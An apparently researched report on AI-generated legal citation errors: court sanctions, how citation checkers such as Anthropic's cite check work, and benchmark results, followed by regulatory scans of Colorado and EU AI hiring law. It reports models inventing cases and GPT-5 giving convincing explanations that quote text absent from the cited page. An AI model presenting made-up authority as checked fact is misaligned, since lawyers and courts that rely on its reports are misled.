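Whoever signs a filing is responsible for its citations, even if someone else wrote it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, eight of nine cited cases did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who drafted the filing $3,000 and two colleagues who had only signed it $1,000 each. In Utah, an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT for a petition that neither lawyer on the case reviewed, and Charlotin records a $1,000 penalty. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. They had admitted not vetting citations from unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*.

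Rules of professional conduct add further duties. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules that most states have adopted in some form, and its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies them to generative AI. It says lawyers must understand a tool's benefits and risks or consult someone who does, and must carefully review its output before submitting it to a court. Managers must set clear policies and supervise the people who use the tools. The opinion is guidance rather than law, and the amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task.

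Courts have added their own requirements, which vary widely. The law firm Ropes & Gray tracks hundreds of court orders on AI. Some forbid its use, some require lawyers to disclose it or verify the output, and others only advise caution. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a 2026 change to Florida's court rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate about AI but decided against it.

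There is a reasonable case for leaving the rules alone, since Rule 11 already forbids citing law that does not exist, regardless of who or what wrote the filing. A certificate could still help self-represented litigants, who are most of the people in Charlotin's database and may never have heard of Rule 11. Florida's wording has the advantage of covering the citations themselves, because a rule that covers only AI use would miss an invented case if the lawyer did not know that a client or clerk had used AI.

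How a lawyer responds after discovering an error affects the penalty. The Ninth Circuit wrote that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI" and told lawyers to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose the error's source. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) recounts that the lawyers behind the "totally fake" and "almost real" citations in Oregon promptly acknowledged them and took steps that satisfied the judge.

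### Why a checking tool does not shift the duty

A lawyer who runs a brief through cite check is still responsible for its citations, because Rule 11 binds the person who signs and a court cannot suspend software. The Ninth Circuit placed the violation "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a program made the mistake.

Buying from a reputable supplier does not help much either. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from the owner of Westlaw. The appeals court wrote in April 2026 that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Charlotin lists CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini as the tools involved in *Lacey v. State Farm*, where two law firms had to pay $31,100.

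Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, not a perfect one. A lawyer who ran a good checker, read the cases and missed a wrong page number would be in a far better position than Brigandi. But a clean report from the checker cannot replace the reading that *Park v. Kim* requires, especially for deciding whether a case supports the claim.

Checking tools may make the duty of reasonable inquiry stricter. Clarke found that the Oregon lawyers had not used even a conventional citator, a service such as Shepard's or KeyCite that shows whether later decisions have overruled or criticised a case. As automatic checks become cheap and common, a lawyer who cites an invented case without running one will find it harder to argue that the inquiry was reasonable.

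## How Claude checks citations

Cite check, Anthropic's automatic citation checker, looks for misquotations, wrong page numbers and sources that do not support the claim. Anthropic's one-sentence entry for the tool in the October gallery does not describe Claude's method or give its error rate. Anthropic says on its product page for legal teams that it tests Claude on citation accuracy, but it gives no scores. Jay Madheswaran, whose company Eve builds litigation software on Claude, told Fortune (2026) that Claude always wins Eve's internal comparisons on "grounding and citation faithfulness". This customer's ranking of models does not show how many bad citations cite check would miss.

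In the plugins Anthropic released in May, Claude labels each citation from a research connector with its source and marks each one from memory with the word "verify", according to a copy of Anthropic's README file that another developer has modified. The labels don't show whether a citation is correct. If the lawyer has connected no research tool, Claude adds a note above the draft that the sources are unverified.

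In its May guide for law firms, Anthropic warns that pilot teams may run into hallucinated citations, and gives checking a citation as an example of a job for a subagent. Cite check may therefore hand each citation to a separate run of Claude, much as the corporate plugin does with contracts, but this is a guess.

### The steps of a check

Any tool that makes the comparison Anthropic describes has to find each citation, identify the source, obtain its text, compare the quotation, check the page, and judge whether the passage supports the sentence. OpenAI's plugin collection includes a cite-checking skill for Midpage, the case law service, that spells out most of these steps. Tessl's *cite-check* reproduces it. The Midpage skill is not Anthropic's method, but its specific instructions make it a useful comparison.

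Lawyers abbreviate citations, which makes them harder to find. After citing a case in full, a brief may refer to it as "Mohawk, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09" or only as "Id. at 809". A search for a case at 130 S. Ct. 608 finds nothing, because *Mohawk* begins on page 599. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) records a model making that failed search before trying the first page. The Midpage skill has the model list every citation before checking any, because it won't check a citation it leaves off the list.

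The tool must match the case name as well as the numbers to identify the source. Liu and colleagues give the example of *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. The decision that begins on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a tool that looked up only the numbers would accept the citation.

The tool then needs the text of the opinion, from a connector or the lawyer's files. A database entry confirming that the case exists is not enough for the remaining steps.

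Ordinary software can compare a quotation with its source, but it has to allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes, and for stray characters in scanned opinions. People have long misquoted sources, too. When Liu and colleagues ran a checker on appeal briefs from before 2022, it found more than ten mistakes by the people who wrote them. One brief quoted a court as saying "so theoretical and broad" when the court had written "so abstract and sweeping".

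Page numbers are harder to check than quotations. The same opinion can appear in several series with different numbering. *Mohawk*, for example, begins on page 100 of volume 558 of the United States Reports and on page 599 of volume 130 of the Supreme Court Reporter. Free copies often have no page breaks, because the numbering comes from commercial publishers. The Midpage skill's instructions are not to attempt pinpoint pages and to state this on the cover of the report, but Anthropic lists wrong page numbers among the faults that cite check flags. To find them, Claude needs a copy with the page breaks of the series that the brief cites, and the lawyer may have to provide it.

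Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, connected its research service to Claude in May (LawSites, *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude*, 2026). That may help subscribers, but according to the README, the service returns research reports with citations, which are no substitute for the numbered pages of the opinions they cite.

### Judging whether a passage supports a claim

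In an invented example, a brief cites page 212 of *Harlow v. Denby* for this sentence:

> A landlord "must return the deposit within thirty days", whether or not the tenant left a forwarding address.

Page 212 of the invented opinion reads:

> A landlord who has the tenant's new address must return the deposit within thirty days. We do not decide what follows when the tenant leaves none.

The brief cites the case for a point that the court declined to decide. The case exists, the cited page is correct and the quotation is exact. The page also covers the right subject and shares most of its vocabulary with the brief.

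The problem gets harder if the opinion lacks its second sentence. The brief's author could argue that the thirty-day rule is general and that the court mentioned the address only because this tenant had left one. The other side could answer that the court limited its rule to landlords who know where to send the money. A tool that returned only "supported" or "unsupported" would be settling a legal argument that the judge should decide.

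A sentence on the page may also summarise the losing side's argument or come from a dissent. When a dissent is presented as the court's ruling, the Midpage skill treats this as a defect to correct, but it sends the lawyer any aggressive reading that might be defensible. This division of labour seems right, though it leaves the lawyer with the slowest work.

LLRX's *I Tested Claude for Word on Some Classic Litigator Tasks* describes a practitioner who ran into the same difficulty with a real brief. The tester used Claude inside Microsoft Word, with a connector to the CourtListener collection of court opinions, and compared the results with those of a checking program the tester had already built. Claude found almost everything the program had found, including invented quotations and rulings that the brief had misstated as their opposite. In one case it showed how an ellipsis had joined two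 rewritten sentences into a single false quotation. It did less well when the brief used a real quotation to claim slightly more than the court had decided. The test covered a single brief and could not reveal errors that both Claude and the program missed.

### When Claude cannot get the source

A tool that cannot find an opinion should report that it could not check the citation. It would be unjustified to call the citation false, and worse to approve it. Failed searches are common. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs and found no match for 2,854 of them in CourtListener, run by the non-profit Free Law Project. Most of the unmatched citations were numbers that Westlaw or Lexis had assigned to decisions in their own databases.

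The researchers then tested models on 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 of them, apparently because it treated absence from the database as proof that a citation was made up. OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 33. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, flagged 14, partly because it searched for the opinion itself when the citation number returned no match. That search can confirm that the case exists, but not that the number in the brief is correct.

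An invented case also appears to the tool as a source that nobody can find. Anthropic's entry for cite check does not list non-existent cases among the faults the tool flags, or explain how the tool labels a citation whose source is missing. A lawyer could check this quickly by adding one invented case and one real but unpublished decision to a test brief.

Models can also leave a check unfinished. Liu and colleagues allowed GPT-5 thirty steps, such as looking up a case or searching an opinion, for each excerpt. Of the missed errors reviewed, 36.7% were missed because GPT-5 ran out of steps. Most of the excerpts contained only a few citations, whereas the longest brief they collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

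The Midpage skill deals with both problems by attaching a comment to every citation. Each comment begins with "OK", "Fix" or "Review", and the model uses "Review" for citations it cannot find. If a tool comments only on the errors it finds, the lawyer cannot tell a citation that passed from one the tool skipped.

### Whether the case is still good law

The Supreme Court overruled its 1945 decision in *House v. Mayo* in *Hohn v. United States* (1998). *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) uses the pair as an example in a test of whether a model can read the later opinion and name the case it overruled. A brief that quoted *House* accurately, cited the right page and described the ruling fairly would pass all three of the checks Anthropic describes, even though it relied on an overruled case.

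A citator tracks how later courts have treated a case. A later court may, for example, distinguish the case, finding the facts too different for the earlier ruling to apply. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) explains that commercial citators mark such cases with coloured flags. An opinion usually decides several points, so a warning flag may concern one that the brief does not use.

Anthropic does not list how later courts have treated a case among the things cite check looks for, so a lawyer should assume that cite check is not a citator. Claude can get some of this information through connectors. Descrybe advertises one that lets Claude review a case's later treatment and verify quotations.

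The Free Law Project's connector has a narrower purpose. Its directory page, Anthropic's *CourtListener*, lists a tool that extracts citations and another that checks them against the database. Free Law Project's *CourtListener Is Now Available Inside Claude* (2026) includes a sample prompt asking Claude to verify a brief's citations and flag "anything that looks off". The sample prompt in Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants* asks only for "any unknown citations", which is closer to what the lookup can establish. Claude can also retrieve opinions through the connector and compare quotations itself, but according to Liu and colleagues, CourtListener does not record whether a case is still good law.

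Filevine, a case management company, offers a citator. *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes how a lawyer can highlight a passage in an opinion and ask whether later courts have undercut that point. In September the company added a tool that checks briefs for invented citations, altered quotations and misdescribed cases. Filevine's chief executive claims the tools perform at least as well as the leading citators. Legora, a Swedish maker of legal AI software, has also announced a citator. Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* reports that it is hiring a team of attorney-editors for the work, which suggests that Legora does not expect a model to do it unaided.

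| Tool | Case exists | Quotation | Page number | Supports the claim | Still good law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite check | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| CourtListener lookup alone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Filevine's citator and brief checker | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes, by passage |
| Midpage skill | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The entries come from the suppliers' descriptions, so "yes" means that the tool attempts the check.

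Established citators are an imperfect standard for newer ones because they make mistakes and often disagree. Ambrogi describes a 2018 study in which Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, examined 357 pairs of cases where at least one of three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg's BCite) had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. All three agreed on only 53 pairs. By Hellyer's count, Shepard's missed or mislabelled the treatment in 33% of the pairs, KeyCite in 38% and BCite in 72%. Because he included only pairs with at least one negative label, these percentages are not the citators' overall error rates.

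Filevine's product manager made a similar comparison this year for a single case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Westlaw listed 28 negative decisions and Lexis listed 13. The lists overlapped by about 41%, which would mean that 12 of the 29 distinct decisions appeared on both. Filevine had an interest in the result, and one case is weak evidence, but the comparison is consistent with Hellyer's findings.

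### An invented brief with six defects

Suppose a brief has 60 citations, six of them defective, and a checking tool catches 90% of the defective citations and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. These rates are also invented.

On average, the tool will catch 5.4 of the six defects. It will also flag 2.7 of the 54 sound citations, making about eight flags in total, a third of them false. Checking eight flags is much less work than checking 60 citations. But if the tool's errors are independent, it has only a 53% chance (0.9^6) of catching all six defects. Nearly half of such briefs would still contain at least one bad citation after the lawyer had dealt with every flag.

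The share of false flags depends heavily on how many of the brief's citations are defective. If only one of the 60 were defective, as might be the case in a careful lawyer's brief, the same tool would produce about four flags, and roughly three of them would be false.

### How many bad citations to expect

Models still produce many bad citations when they write from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying or completing case citations without access to any sources, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. On tasks that involved recalling a case, 20 of the 21 gave a specific but wrong or barely relevant answer more than 94% of the time, when they could have declined to answer.

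Drafting a whole document is easier, because the model can choose cases it knows well. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 of their citations. The early versions invented or misnamed about 25% of their citations, but the best version from 2024 did so for only 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, or about four citations in a brief with 60. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so checking them would take a person longer.

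Grounding reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Stanford researchers tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieved documents before answering, some of which were advertised as free of hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with 58% or more for general-purpose models in an earlier study. Those results come from an older generation of products, and the two studies used different questions, so the difference in rates is only a rough measure of how much grounding helps. The Stanford figures also count flawed answers, not defective citations.

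Most bad citations may well point to real law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations to numbered legal provisions by 15 models. Just over half were correct, 45.2% referred to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% referred to a provision that did not exist. A tool that checked only whether a provision existed would have caught about one in thirty of the bad citations. The proportions may be different for American case law, where a model has to recall a case name, a volume and a page instead of a statute number. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model.

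### How well models catch bad citations

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models could judge if a source supports a claim, separately from the search for sources. The study used about 2,000 real citations from federal court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma left some intact and altered others, then gave each model the paragraph containing the citation and the cited text, usually a single page.

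When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the 14 model set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the substitutions. When the replacement was another case cited nearby in the same opinion, they caught 74% to 93%. In the hardest test, Verma kept the right case and changed only the page, and the set-ups caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

In one example, a court had quoted a sentence about reading statements in context, taken from a case on Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among the city's casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence that does not appear on page 371. In about two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined, the model's explanation attributed an express statement to the page that was not there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would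 have found it convincing.

Many of these errors could have been caught without legal judgement. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a sentence containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have exposed most of these errors. Cite check's accuracy could therefore depend heavily on whether it runs such a search or relies on Claude to compare quotations by reading.

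Verma also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 77% of the wrong pages in briefs, up from 54%, while the share of sound citations it wrongly flagged rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%. Other models wrongly flagged many more sound citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, caught 91% of the wrong pages but wrongly flagged 37% of the sound citations, three times as many as before.

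Claude's original false-flag rate is close to the one in the invented brief, but Claude's catch rate is far lower. If all six defects were wrong pages, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about three and would have a 2.5% chance of catching all six. With the stricter instructions, that chance would be 21%.

The models may have done slightly better than these figures suggest. The legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels in 84% to 88% of cases, and an altered page can support a claim by chance. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5, but greater general ability did not reliably help in this test. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on wrong pages than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

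Liu and colleagues tested the whole process, including the search for sources. They planted errors in excerpts from 245 appeal briefs and added 300 statements that language models had written about cases. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8 with web search and a CourtListener connector, caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5, running in software the researchers built for the task, caught 84.4%, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct.

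| Planted error | Caught by Claude Code | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 93.5% | 100% |
| Name and number do not match | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 3.6% | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | 71.7% | 95.2% |
| Source does not support the claim | 66.4% | 83.2% |

This was not a test of cite check, which may use different instructions and a different model. Claude Code's very low score on wrong pages is probably due in large part to the database, because about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A lawyer could remove that obstacle by giving cite check properly numbered copies, but Verma's results suggest that it would still miss many wrong pages.

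The scores for unsupported claims look better than Verma's, but the test was probably easier. Of the 300 statements written by language models, 258 were wrong, so a tool that marked all of them wrong would have scored well. About a quarter of the citations in the whole collection were defective, compared with a tenth in the invented brief. If Claude Code flagged sound citations in the brief at the same rate as in the collection, only about half its flags would be correct.

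*The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, recommends having a model retrieve the full text of every source, check each quotation and claim against it, and then pass the work to a second model. If two tools with the same rates made unrelated mistakes, using both on the invented brief would raise the chance of catching all six defects from 53% to 94%, but would also raise the number of false flags from three to about five. But in Verma's test, all 14 set-ups, from three companies, did worst on citations to the wrong page of the right case, so a second model would probably pass many of the same bad citations as the first.

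## How Claude maps upcoming regulations and compares laws

For the regulatory horizon scan and the jurisdiction survey matrix, Claude starts with a question and has to find the law that answers it, whereas in cite check the citations are already in the document. According to Anthropic, the scan's timeline groups upcoming rules by topic and gives each rule an impact score and a link to an official source.

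Anthropic describes each of the two tools in only a few sentences, but the instructions in its May plugins again give some idea of how Claude probably does the work.

### From a description to a timeline

A scan's results depend on the lawyer's description of the business. A retailer that says only that it sells outdoor clothing will probably see rules on packaging, product safety and refunds. If it doesn't mention that it uses software to score job applicants, Claude has little reason to look for laws on automated hiring. The lawyer can easily prevent this by describing how the company treats its staff and handles data, as well as what it sells.

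Claude then has to find the rules. Anthropic's *reg-feed-watcher* (2026), part of the regulatory plugin, has Claude collect new items from feeds, which are lists of updates that software can read. It includes a catalogue of sources for American federal and state law, the European Union, Britain and other countries, along with secondary publishers that collect news from elsewhere. A rule that appears in none of the chosen sources cannot reach the timeline. Harvey advertises that its competing scan draws on more than 12,000 sources. A lawyer in Denver mostly needs to know whether the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page is among them, which the total doesn't show.

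Most new rules are irrelevant to any given company, so Claude also has to filter them out. In the regulatory plugin, the user sets how significant a change must be, and Claude drops anything below that threshold. Anthropic writes in its instructions that "unfiltered feeds are noise". But Claude may discard a rule that matters, and a lawyer who sees only the finished timeline can't tell whether Claude rejected a missing rule or never found it.

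Anthropic's *reg-gap-analysis*, from the privacy plugin, first checks whether a regulation applies to the company, based on its location, its sector and the law's thresholds. Thresholds are easy to misread. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) gives an example from unemployment insurance. Colorado's statute and the federal one use almost the same words to define an employer as someone who employs at least one person on 20 days of the year, each in a different week. Google's Gemini correctly put the Colorado threshold at 20 days but misstated the federal one as 20 weeks.

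### Which laws reach the retailer

Suppose a clothing retailer has shops in Denver and Lyon. It buys software that scores applicants for jobs in both cities, and a recruiter interviews the ten with the highest scores.

The relevant Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates automated decision-making technology. It covers software whose output "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as whether to hire them. This means the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Using software's scores to choose ten interviewees almost certainly qualifies. Software that only summarised each application for the recruiter would probably fall outside the law, so Claude needs to know what the retailer's software does.

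For decisions from 1 January 2027, the retailer must tell applicants that it uses the software, which it can do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. A rejected applicant can ask how to correct wrong personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The retailer must also keep records for three years.

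Some details depend on rules that the state's Attorney General has to write. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that the August draft asked the public to help choose between two tests for when a tool counts. An answer about a borderline tool that was correct in August might therefore be wrong under the final rules.

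In Lyon, the retailer has to look at the EU's AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, names employment among them. The retailer is a deployer, meaning it uses the software but did not make it. Deployers have fewer duties than makers, but their duties include arranging human oversight.

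If the retailer only shipped jackets to French customers and hired nobody in Europe, the AI Act's hiring duties would probably not apply to it. A scan that knew only that the company "sells in the EU" and "uses AI in hiring" could easily combine the two facts and put the Act on the timeline anyway. That mistake would give a lawyer some unnecessary reading, which is far less serious than leaving the Act out when the retailer does hire in Lyon.

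### The Colorado date

Colorado passed its first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state later delayed the law's start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces the old law from 1 January 2027.

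The new act changed the duties as well as the date. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it leaves out the old law's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. A retailer that ran a scan on 1 May and started work the next day could have paid consultants for an impact assessment that it no longer needed two weeks later. Correcting only the date on the timeline would have left the wrong duties listed beside it.

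Old dates also remain on the web long after they change. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) appeared on 8 June, 25 days after the governor signed the replacement law, and gave an enforcement deadline 22 days away. A scan that drew on news sites might have repeated the old date.

Better sources can mislead too. Davis Polk's summary says the January date depends on the Attorney General finishing the rules in time. Under section 5 of the act, a few provisions, such as the power to make rules, took effect at once, and the rest take effect on 1 January 2027 with no such condition. A company that relied on the summary might hope for a delay that the statute does not provide.

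Read literally, Section 5 also delays the repeal of the old law until 1 January 2027, because the repeal is part of the new act. The old duties would therefore remain in force for the second half of 2026, even though a court had blocked their enforcement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the old law "never implemented", which is fair as a description of practice. A timeline with one dot per law can't show that a law is in force but unenforceable.

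On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date. The rules had taken longer than planned. On the official page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Colorado Attorney General promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the interim draft that businesses commented on in October is dated 6 October. The page also pairs the new act's name with the old bill's number, which could lead a person or a program to the wrong text.

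### The European date

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply at different times. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

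The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments on 26 March and its final position on 16 June. The regulation postponing the deadline appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. Throughout June, a scan that gave 2 August 2026 was legally correct, but it would have been poor advice without a note that a postponement was close.

The table shows what an accurate scan for the retailer would have reported on three dates in 2026.

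| Date of scan | Colorado hiring duties start | EU high-risk hiring duties start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 30 June 2026, with enforcement blocked | 2 August 2026, with a postponement under discussion |
| 1 June | 1 January 2027, with different duties | 2 August 2026, with a postponement under discussion |
| 1 August | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

Both deadlines were postponed, so a retailer relying on an old scan would have prepared too early and lost some money. But a scan on 1 May might have given Colorado a low score because a court had blocked the law, and a lawyer who then stopped watching the state would have missed a new law two weeks later.

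A link to an official source does not solve this. The Official Journal keeps the 2024 text of the AI Act as first published, with the old date, and Colorado's 2024 bill is also an official document. A lawyer who opened either would find the same date as on the timeline and might reasonably stop there. A better check is to look for later amendments, much as a lawyer uses a citator to find later cases.

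Not every date in the AI Act moved. The 2026 regulation also includes a ban on AI systems made to produce non-consensual intimate images, which takes effect on 2 December 2026. Software that confused this date with the one for the retailer's hiring duties would list those duties a year early. The provision on AI literacy, which concerns how well staff understand the AI they use, has applied since February 2025. The EU softened it this summer, so companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. A scan of *upcoming* rules might leave this provision out because it is already in force.

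The retailer may need more than the correct date to know when it has to act. If a supplier put a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act generally covers it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The retailer's current software could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules until the supplier decides to make a major update, and scanning legal sources won't reveal that decision.

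### What goes into an impact score

Anthropic does not explain how Claude calculates the impact score. If the retailer's scan gave Colorado's law 7 out of 10 and the AI Act 4, the lower score might reflect the later start date, lighter duties, or a decision by Claude that the existing software is exempt. The retailer would most need to know about the exemption, because it could end when the supplier next redesigns the software.

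Enforcement is hard to score as well. In Colorado, only the Attorney General can enforce the new duties, and a company that can fix a violation normally gets 60 days to do so, which makes an honest mistake in early 2027 less alarming. But the Attorney General can skip the 60 days for knowing or repeated violations, and the 60-day provision expires on 1 January 2030. That date belongs on the retailer's timeline, although no new duty begins then.

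In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responds for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, to a letter in which the Attorney General's department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that the statement does not bind the department and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but its objection is still a good reason not to lower an impact score much because of such a promise.

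Lawyers can ask Claude to tailor an artifact, so one remedy is to replace the single score with separate columns for whether the law applies, how certain that is, when the duties start, how much work they require and what happens if the company doesn't comply. A lawyer can dispute any one of those entries much more easily than a single score of 4.

### One question across several states

The jurisdiction survey matrix shows the answer to one legal question for each state or country the lawyer names. It marks each answer as yes, no or conditional, and links every cell to the law that supports it. It suits questions with short answers.

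Laws on hiring software show the kinds of limits that "conditional" has to cover. A lawyer might ask whether a state regulates such software when a person makes the final decision. Colorado does if the output affects the outcome. California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply only when the software substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, an employer avoids them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's rules also apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds: over about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no such exclusion for small companies and also covers non-profits.

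"Conditional" would be the right mark for California, but an employer could do little with it without knowing the conditions. The cell needs a sentence explaining them as well as a link.

Anthropic's example is data breach notification law, which requires companies to tell people when someone has gained access to their personal information. Every American state has such a law. Colorado adopted a 30-day deadline in 2018, Texas adopted a 60-day deadline in 2019, and California's 30-day deadline took effect in January 2026.

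| State | Limit for telling residents | Clock starts when the company | Must it tell them within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30 days | discovers or learns of the breach | Yes or conditional |
| Colorado | 30 days | determines that a breach occurred | Yes or conditional |
| Texas | 60 days | determines that a breach occurred | No |

California and Colorado could get the same mark and still have different deadlines. If a company noticed something suspicious on 1 March and confirmed on 15 March that it was a breach, Colorado's 30 days would run from 15 March, while California's might already have begun. Both states also allow delays, for example when notice would interfere with a police investigation, so either could reasonably be marked "conditional". A lawyer who wants to compare the cells has to tell Claude which exceptions count.

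Before 2026, California required notice without unreasonable delay but set no number of days. A table from December 2025 would therefore have been out of date within weeks. Legislatures amend these laws often, so anyone handling a breach should check the current statute rather than rely on the table.

### Tests on unemployment insurance law

The best evidence on how well AI can survey state laws comes from unemployment insurance. States run their own programmes within a federal framework, so their laws cover the same subjects but differ in detail. Every year, lawyers at the U.S. Department of Labor spend about six months comparing these laws and publish around 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho, of Stanford University, turned the 2023 edition into a test called LaborBench, with about 3,700 questions and answers. A typical question is whether a person in a given state can have income tax withheld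 from their benefits.

Five models answered questions using provisions retrieved from a collection of state laws. The best, from the Gemini family, was right 68% of the time. The systems were better at finding the relevant law than at interpreting it. With suitable instructions, their top five citations included the right provision 93% of the time. All five models are now far out of date, so the accuracy figure is a poor guide to how current models perform.

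*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench to test three tools built for this kind of survey. Two are commercial products from Westlaw and LexisNexis, and the third is the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a research system from Stanford. STARA divides a legal code into its sections, adds the definitions and cross-references each section depends on, and then has a language model decide which sections are relevant.

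| Tool | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial products failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's answered "yes" far too often, producing 596 false positives. Asked which states can take food stamp debts out of unemployment benefits, it wrongly named 20 states, in some cases because it had found a law about child support debts. Lexis+ AI answered "yes" less readily but missed most of the rules. On average it would have found three out of ten. About seven in ten of its "yes" answers were right, so a lawyer who checked only those could have been fairly satisfied with the results.

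The score was corrected because the test had at first counted it as an error when STARA found a rule that was missing from the Department of Labor's tables. The researchers then read the statutes and concluded that STARA was right in 135 of 181 such cases. For example, the department listed ten states with programmes that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits. STARA found nine of them and five more that the department had left out. Expert lawyers had six months and still missed well over a hundred provisions, so a human survey is not a safe standard of completeness either.

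The test may overstate STARA's lead over its rivals. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, and the researchers fully corrected only its score. When they checked three questions for all the tools, they found that some apparent errors by the commercial products were also correct, though only 5 of 47 for Westlaw. Westlaw's product accepted at most 300 characters per question, so it received less explanation than the others. The test also counts STARA's "no" as correct when both STARA and the department overlooked a law, so even 92% may be too high.

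Some of STARA's errors could also occur in a matrix. STARA described how Michigan calculates weekly benefits by quoting a provision that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The provision is still in the code, so the quotation and link would have passed a check. STARA also missed some rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because it searched only statutes, and those states had set the rules in regulations or agency policy.

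In a small comparison, 12 of 24 answers from Lexis+ AI changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. If Claude's matrix behaves similarly, running it on a few states at a time would be worth the extra work. A lawyer can check by running it both ways and comparing the tables.

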